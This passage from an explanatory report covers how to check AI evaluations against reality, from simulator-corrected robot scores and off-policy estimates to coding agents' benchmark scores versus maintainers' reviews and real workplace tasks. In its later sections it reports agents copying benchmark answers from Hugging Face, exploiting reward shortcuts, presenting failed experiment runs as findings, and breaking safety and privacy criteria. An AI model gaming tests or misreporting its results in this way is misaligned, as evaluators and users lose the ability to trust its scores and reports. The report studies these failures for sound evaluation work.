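variance of the difference = 2(1 − ρ) × variance of the real scores

At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is 40% of the variance of the real scores, so the evaluator could use up to 60% fewer real trials. At 0.5 the correction saves no trials, and below 0.5 it adds more noise than it removes. This correlation compares single trips, or small groups of trips, by one policy, which are much harder to predict than the whole-policy averages compared in the earlier tables.

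Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. They gave it about 120 other objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each one from a photograph. They averaged each object's score over five starting positions. To make the simulated scores steadier, they ran 20 slightly different attempts in simulation for each real starting position. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. This reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter.

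A second experiment used π0, which picked up objects from four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59, and SureSim saved just over a fifth of the real trials. When the researchers left out the fourth position, which was the hardest, the correlation fell to −0.05 and SureSim saved no trials. The simulator predicted that the fourth position would be harder, but not which objects the robot would drop from the other three.

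More simulated trials don't solve this. Badithela and colleagues tried up to 50,000 and found that the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000, because the number of real trials limited how narrow it could get. A team can therefore run a small batch of paired trials first. If the differences between simulated and real scores vary as much as the real scores do, its money is better spent on real trials than on simulation.

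The real trips also have to be chosen at random from the conditions the evaluator cares about. If an engineer repeats only the trips that are easy to set up, the correction will apply to those trips and may be wrong for the rest. Badithela and colleagues had to compromise on this requirement because their additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones.

### Estimating performance from logs

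Sometimes there is no simulator, but there are records of an older policy at work. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how well a new policy would do, without running it. A hospital might want such an estimate before changing how it doses a drug.

The simplest method gives more weight to the logged attempts that the new policy would have been likely to make. Suppose the old cup robot lined up its gripper in half of its attempts and grasped quickly in the other half, choosing at random. The new policy lines up 90% of the time. Each careful attempt in the log then gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and each quick one gets 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. If careful attempts always succeed and quick ones succeed 80% of the time, the estimate is

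0.5 × 1.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.98

This is exactly what the new policy would achieve, although it has never run. For an attempt with many steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

weight = Π (new policy's probability of the logged action / old policy's probability of it)

The product makes the method fail over long horizons. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the weight after 50 steps is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. One attempt with that weight would outweigh thousands of others and almost entirely determine the estimate.

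Such extreme attempts are rare, but the problem arises even without them, when the two policies differ only slightly at each step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The ratios of new to old probabilities are then 1.2 and 0.8. After 50 steps, 1,000 logged attempts provide about as much information as 140 equally weighted ones. After 200 steps, they provide less than a single equally weighted attempt would.

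The log must also record the old policy's probabilities, and the old policy must sometimes have taken every action that the new one might take. Many real controllers follow fixed rules that always choose the same action in the same situation, so even their longest logs have no record of what would have happened if they had acted differently.

Other methods avoid multiplying ratios. Fitted Q evaluation trains a network to predict the future reward Q after each logged state s and action a, assuming that the new policy π takes over from the next state s′:

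Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the logged reward and γ is the discount factor. This method works better over long horizons, but the network has to extrapolate when the new policy chooses an action that is rare in the log. Evaluators can also learn a model of the environment from the log and run the new policy inside it, but they then face all the problems of checking a simulator.

Two benchmark studies compared these methods on tasks where the researchers could also run the new policy and measure its actual performance. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) found no method that was always best. Methods based on weights did badly when tasks were long or the two policies differed a lot, and methods like fitted Q evaluation usually did better. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues,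 2021) used harder tasks, including simulated robots, and also found no method that was best on every task.

An evaluator with only a log can't tell which estimate is right, so choosing a method is itself a problem. Estimates from logs are most useful for short sequences of decisions, or for dropping clearly bad policies before a careful real-world trial. They can't replace that trial for a robot that takes thousands of steps without a reset.

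### A drone that raced people

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reported one of the clearest successes in moving a policy from a simulator to a real machine. The drone, Swift, learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then flew through a series of gates using only its own camera and motion sensors.

The first simulator wasn't accurate enough, so the team flew the real drone and recorded how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They built models of these differences, added them to the simulator and trained the policy further. SureSim instead uses real trials to correct a score after testing.

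Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track. It won 15 of 25 races, and its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time. The simulator could predict Swift's speed around the track but not how often it would win, because Swift had trained alone. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

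Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human pilots, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 41% to 77% for its true win rate. It relied on the track looking as it did when the team collected its data, so a change in lighting could have made it fail. It also hadn't been trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could often carry on if their drones still worked.

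## Checking software agents' scores against real work

A coding benchmark differs from real work in how it defines success. The benchmark counts a task as done when the result passes a check, while an employer wants work that somebody can use. The agent edits real files and runs real programs, so there is no gap like the difference in physics between a simulated kitchen and a real one.

Evaluators have three ways to find out how much this matters.

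| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judge work that passed automatic tests | How much of it they would accept, and what is wrong with the rest | Whether the agent would fix the faults if somebody pointed them out |
| Agents do an organisation's own tasks | Whether their work meets the standard for its staff | How they would do in an organisation with other tasks |
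| Researchers measure people's work with and without agents | Whether the work gets done faster or better | Why, or whether the result still holds for newer models |

### Patches that pass the tests

Programmers propose a change to a shared project as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. SWE-Bench Verified uses problems from such projects but scores solutions with automatic tests instead of maintainers' reviews.

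In 2025, METR compared test results with human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects and passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them. METR's staff then read the code and found nothing they could merge as it stood. They estimated that even the passing patches needed about 26 more minutes of a developer's time, for example to add missing documentation and tests. The study covered only one model and a few unusually large tasks, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the code.

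METR (2026) then ran a larger study with four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-Bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. Nobody told them who or what had written each patch.

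The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect differences of opinion. METR corrected for this by dividing:

adjusted merge rate = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

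The correction is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 54% to 80%, so the model in the example could have an adjusted rate from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The human patches had also already been reviewed, whereas the agents got one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

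Some of the rejected patches only broke the project's conventions, while others damaged other code or didn't solve the problem. The difference matters to a buyer because an agent can learn a style guide from its instructions, but somebody has to find a hidden bug. Test scores don't distinguish these kinds of failure. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

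METR also checked whether the tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. So the errors on this benchmark mostly inflated the agents' scores.

The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

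### An organisation's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no help.

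Staff graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these criteria on average. They consider this a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it.

Meeting 65% of the criteria also doesn't mean doing 65% of the work, because the remaining criteria may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader could give it credit for running the experiment and writing it up, even though its conclusion was wrong.

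Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores are nearly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so using a model to grade such tasks is risky.

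A single index can hide large differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an earlier example. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. The overall lead came partly from mathematics, which is little help to a company that needs a model for programming.

The choice of real tasks matters just as much. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite its weakness in software engineering, whereas Epoch had ranked it well behind Fable 5.2. Both rankings can be right because the two organisations chose different work.

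Epoch's figures also come from very few tasks. If the difference between two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 points would only just be distinguishable from zero. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on the choice of tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If an organisation removes every task that a model masters, models will always appear to fail at everything, so it should keep reporting the tasks it removes.

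METR's capability update of November 2026 also included work that calls for judgement and offers no quick feedback. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Interpreting the first result requires knowing how many evaluations designed by people the employees would have found useful, since most early research ideas fail.

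Testing only separate tasks may also fail to show how well an agent combines them. *DeliverBench* rebuilt 11 professional projects from real materials with the help of 13 experts. Nearly two thirds of the input files arrive after the project has started, and later subtasks use the agent's own earlier work. All seven systems tested scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the subtasks. Part of this drop occurs because the final score also covers whether the files agree with each other and meet the client's conditions.

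One of the examples shows why those criteria are needed. In a financial project, a client corrected a payment from 4,841.5 to 4,249.2. The agent recorded the correction in a note but left the old figure in the schedule, so the calculations still used it. A grader that checked only whether the agent had noticed the correction would have passed the work. On average, the systems scored 76 out of 100 for completeness but only 54 for usability.

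### What happens to people's work

Neither method shows whether an agent saves time. A flawed patch may still be a useful start, and even a perfect one takes time to check.

Suppose a programmer needs an hour to fix a bug. Giving the agent instructions takes 5 minutes and reviewing its patch takes 15. If the patch isn't good enough, the programmer throws it away and does the job alone:

expected time = 5 + 15 + (1 − p) × 60

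Here p is the chance that the patch is good enough. If the programmer takes p to be the benchmark score of 60%, the expected time is 44 minutes, a saving of 27%. If only half of the passing patches are actually acceptable, p is 30% and the expected time is 62 minutes, slightly slower than working without the agent. Repairing bad patches instead of discarding them could restore the saving.

In early 2025, METR measured the effect directly in a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial involved 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Survey estimates of how much time AI saves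 can therefore be badly wrong.

That figure is now out of date. It describes tools from early 2025, used by developers whom an assistant could teach little about their own code. METR (2025) then ran a larger version of the trial with around 40 developers. In February 2026, METR reported that the new data suggested more recent models do speed developers up materially (*Progress Report*, 2026). It also concluded that the trial method had become unreliable.

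Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for five of ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developers hold back four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving is only 8%.

Many developers also now run several agents at once, so time per task no longer measures how much they get done. Suppose three tasks would each take an hour alone, and a developer completes them side by side in 90 minutes. Each task appears to take 50% longer, even though the developer is finishing two tasks an hour instead of one.

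When people refuse to work without AI, researchers can compare two models instead. In a November 2026 pilot, users of Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A pilot is only a first indication, and this comparison doesn't show how fast the same people would have been without AI.

METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its conclusion that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that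 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also draws on Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it is not independent evidence that benchmark gains carry over to real work.

### Why scores and work diverge

Benchmark tasks are usually more clearly specified than real ones, though some leave out information the agent needs. Maintainers and contributors often settle the details of a change in a long discussion. If a benchmark keeps only the first message and the final tests, the agent has to guess those details.

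OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found many cases like this in SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Software first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34%). Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

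These faults can raise or lower a score. The best score on the benchmark rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of all tasks. Weak tests, which reviewers named as the main fault in 4% to 9% of all tasks, could explain some of these passes. For the rest, the model must have met an unstated requirement, either by guessing correctly or because it had seen the solution before.

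OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-Bench Verified, which it had found to be contaminated (models had seen the answers in training). The faulty tasks have less effect on Froger and colleagues' comparison of separate tasks with long sessions, because the same ones appear on both sides.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, lists faults in agent benchmarks for developers to check for. It mainly requires that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that the grader passes the agent only if it has solved the task. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, for example, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some customers in the test make requests that the airline's rules forbid and the correct outcome is then an unchanged database.

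An evaluator can catch many of these problems with two dummy runs before testing any model. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and a correct solution written by a person should pass. Neither run shows whether the grader would also accept a different correct solution, so somebody has to read a sample of the failures to check.

Agents can also exploit a benchmark in ways that its developers didn't foresee. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used a language model to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and copied the answer. Others took actions that would be disastrous in real use, such as paying for a flight with the wrong credit card.

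The logs also showed faults in the evaluation. One harness for τ-bench had leaked information about the test to the agent, so Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results from that harness. Agents on AssistantBench were told not to guess, and some models followed this instruction so strictly that they withheld correct answers they had found, which made their scores too low.

Evaluators who find a shortcut in a task may change the benchmark as well as the score. METR removed 15 tasks and rewrote 40 others when it prepared *Time Horizon 1.1*. It says most of these had confusing instructions, scoring mistakes or an easy way to earn the reward without doing the work.

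### A hundred everyday tasks in five harnesses

A benchmark score may also come from a different harness than the one a customer will use. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harness matters. Its 100 tasks are based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The agent gets a folder of messy and sometimes contradictory files. To pass, it must meet every criterion, including safety criteria such as not disclosing private information.

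The December 2026 version covers 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses. The table shows the success rates of four leading models.

| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |

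GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2 in OpenAI's Codex but lower in Anthropic's Claude Code. Across all the models, the harness affected scores much less than the model did. The typical range was 48 percentage points between models in the same harness and 8 points between harnesses for the same model. Among the five best models, however, the range was 8 points between models and 10 points between harnesses. Koc and colleagues caution that they chose those five by their scores, which narrows the range between models. Even so, someone choosing between leading models should test them in the harness they plan to use.

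ShellBench also shows how strict grading can make agents look worse than they are. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a dinner and name the files that determined the choice. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent didn't name all the required files. Most of these answers would still be good enough for a user who only needed a restaurant, though they might not be for someone who had to justify the expense.

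A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks. When people checked a sample of its decisions, they confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Because scoring was all-or-nothing, one wrong fail could make a good attempt count as a failure. GPT-6.1 Sol was also one of the models being compared, and came third. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole attempts, so neither the size nor the direction of any bias in the final scores is known.

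Of the 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11% failed at least one safety criterion. A benchmark that scored only correctness would have passed them all. The true share may be lower, since people confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures in the sample. If that proportion held throughout, the share would be about 7%. Some of the broken rules were minor, and the share doesn't measure how much harm the agents would have caused.

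### Where agents did better than their scores

Some of the largest projects of 2026 suggest that agents do not always perform worse in practice than on benchmarks.

Cotra describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large video game to a new platform. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people had expected and better than a simple reading of the agents' time horizons implied. The best horizon on METR's tasks at the time was about 12 hours. Cotra estimates that on extremely well-specified software, agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours in March 2026.

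Mathematics has produced even clearer examples. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Claude's help. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October, Axiom Math had announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents supervised by the company's staff completed it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments.

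No ordinary benchmark could have predicted these results. A model can score 100% on a set of problems with known answers, but that score doesn't show how much more it could do. Benchmarks also tend to limit an agent's time and computing power, while a company that badly wants a result can run dozens of agents for weeks.

These cases also have weaknesses as evidence. People choose which successes to publish, and nobody knows how many similar projects failed, whereas a benchmark score includes failures. Experts were also involved: Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, and Axiom Math's staff directed its agents. The projects show what agents can achieve with skilled people and a large budget, which may be far more than an ordinary customer gets from one attempt.

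### What separates the two kinds of case

In the projects where agents did better than expected, people could specify almost all the requirements in advance, and the agents could check their work against them any number of times. Lean accepts or rejects each proof step, so an agent can try thousands of bad ideas and keep only the correct steps. An agent writing a C compiler can test it on any C program by comparing the result with an established compiler's. Such checks make long tasks less of a problem because the agent can find and fix its mistakes before they affect later work.

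The maintainers, by contrast, rejected patches for reasons that the tests didn't cover. Epoch's staff wanted a clear chart and an experiment worth running, but no program could have checked whether the agent had produced either. Hong and colleagues found the same division within their own tasks, where models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgement. The difficulty also affects training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it may take years to find out that a research direction was good.

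The size of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. How much of the requirement the check covers matters more. Agents proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to settle for more than 160 years, yet in the same month models failed to design an evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use.

Even a formal proof can have requirements that its checker doesn't test, such as readability. Lean could certify the 17-million-line proof, but a mathematician who wants to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true would struggle to read it. A version with 76,000 lines, no more correct than the first, followed five days later.

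An organisation can apply this distinction by asking whether it would accept work that had passed an automatic check but that nobody had read. It might accept a program that converts old files to a new format, if it can compare every converted file with the original. An agent might then do better than its benchmark scores suggest, because it can keep trying until the files match. The organisation would almost certainly not accept an unread report to the board. For such reports, it should assume that the agent's score is too optimistic, have its own staff judge a sample, and include their time when it works out what the agent saves.
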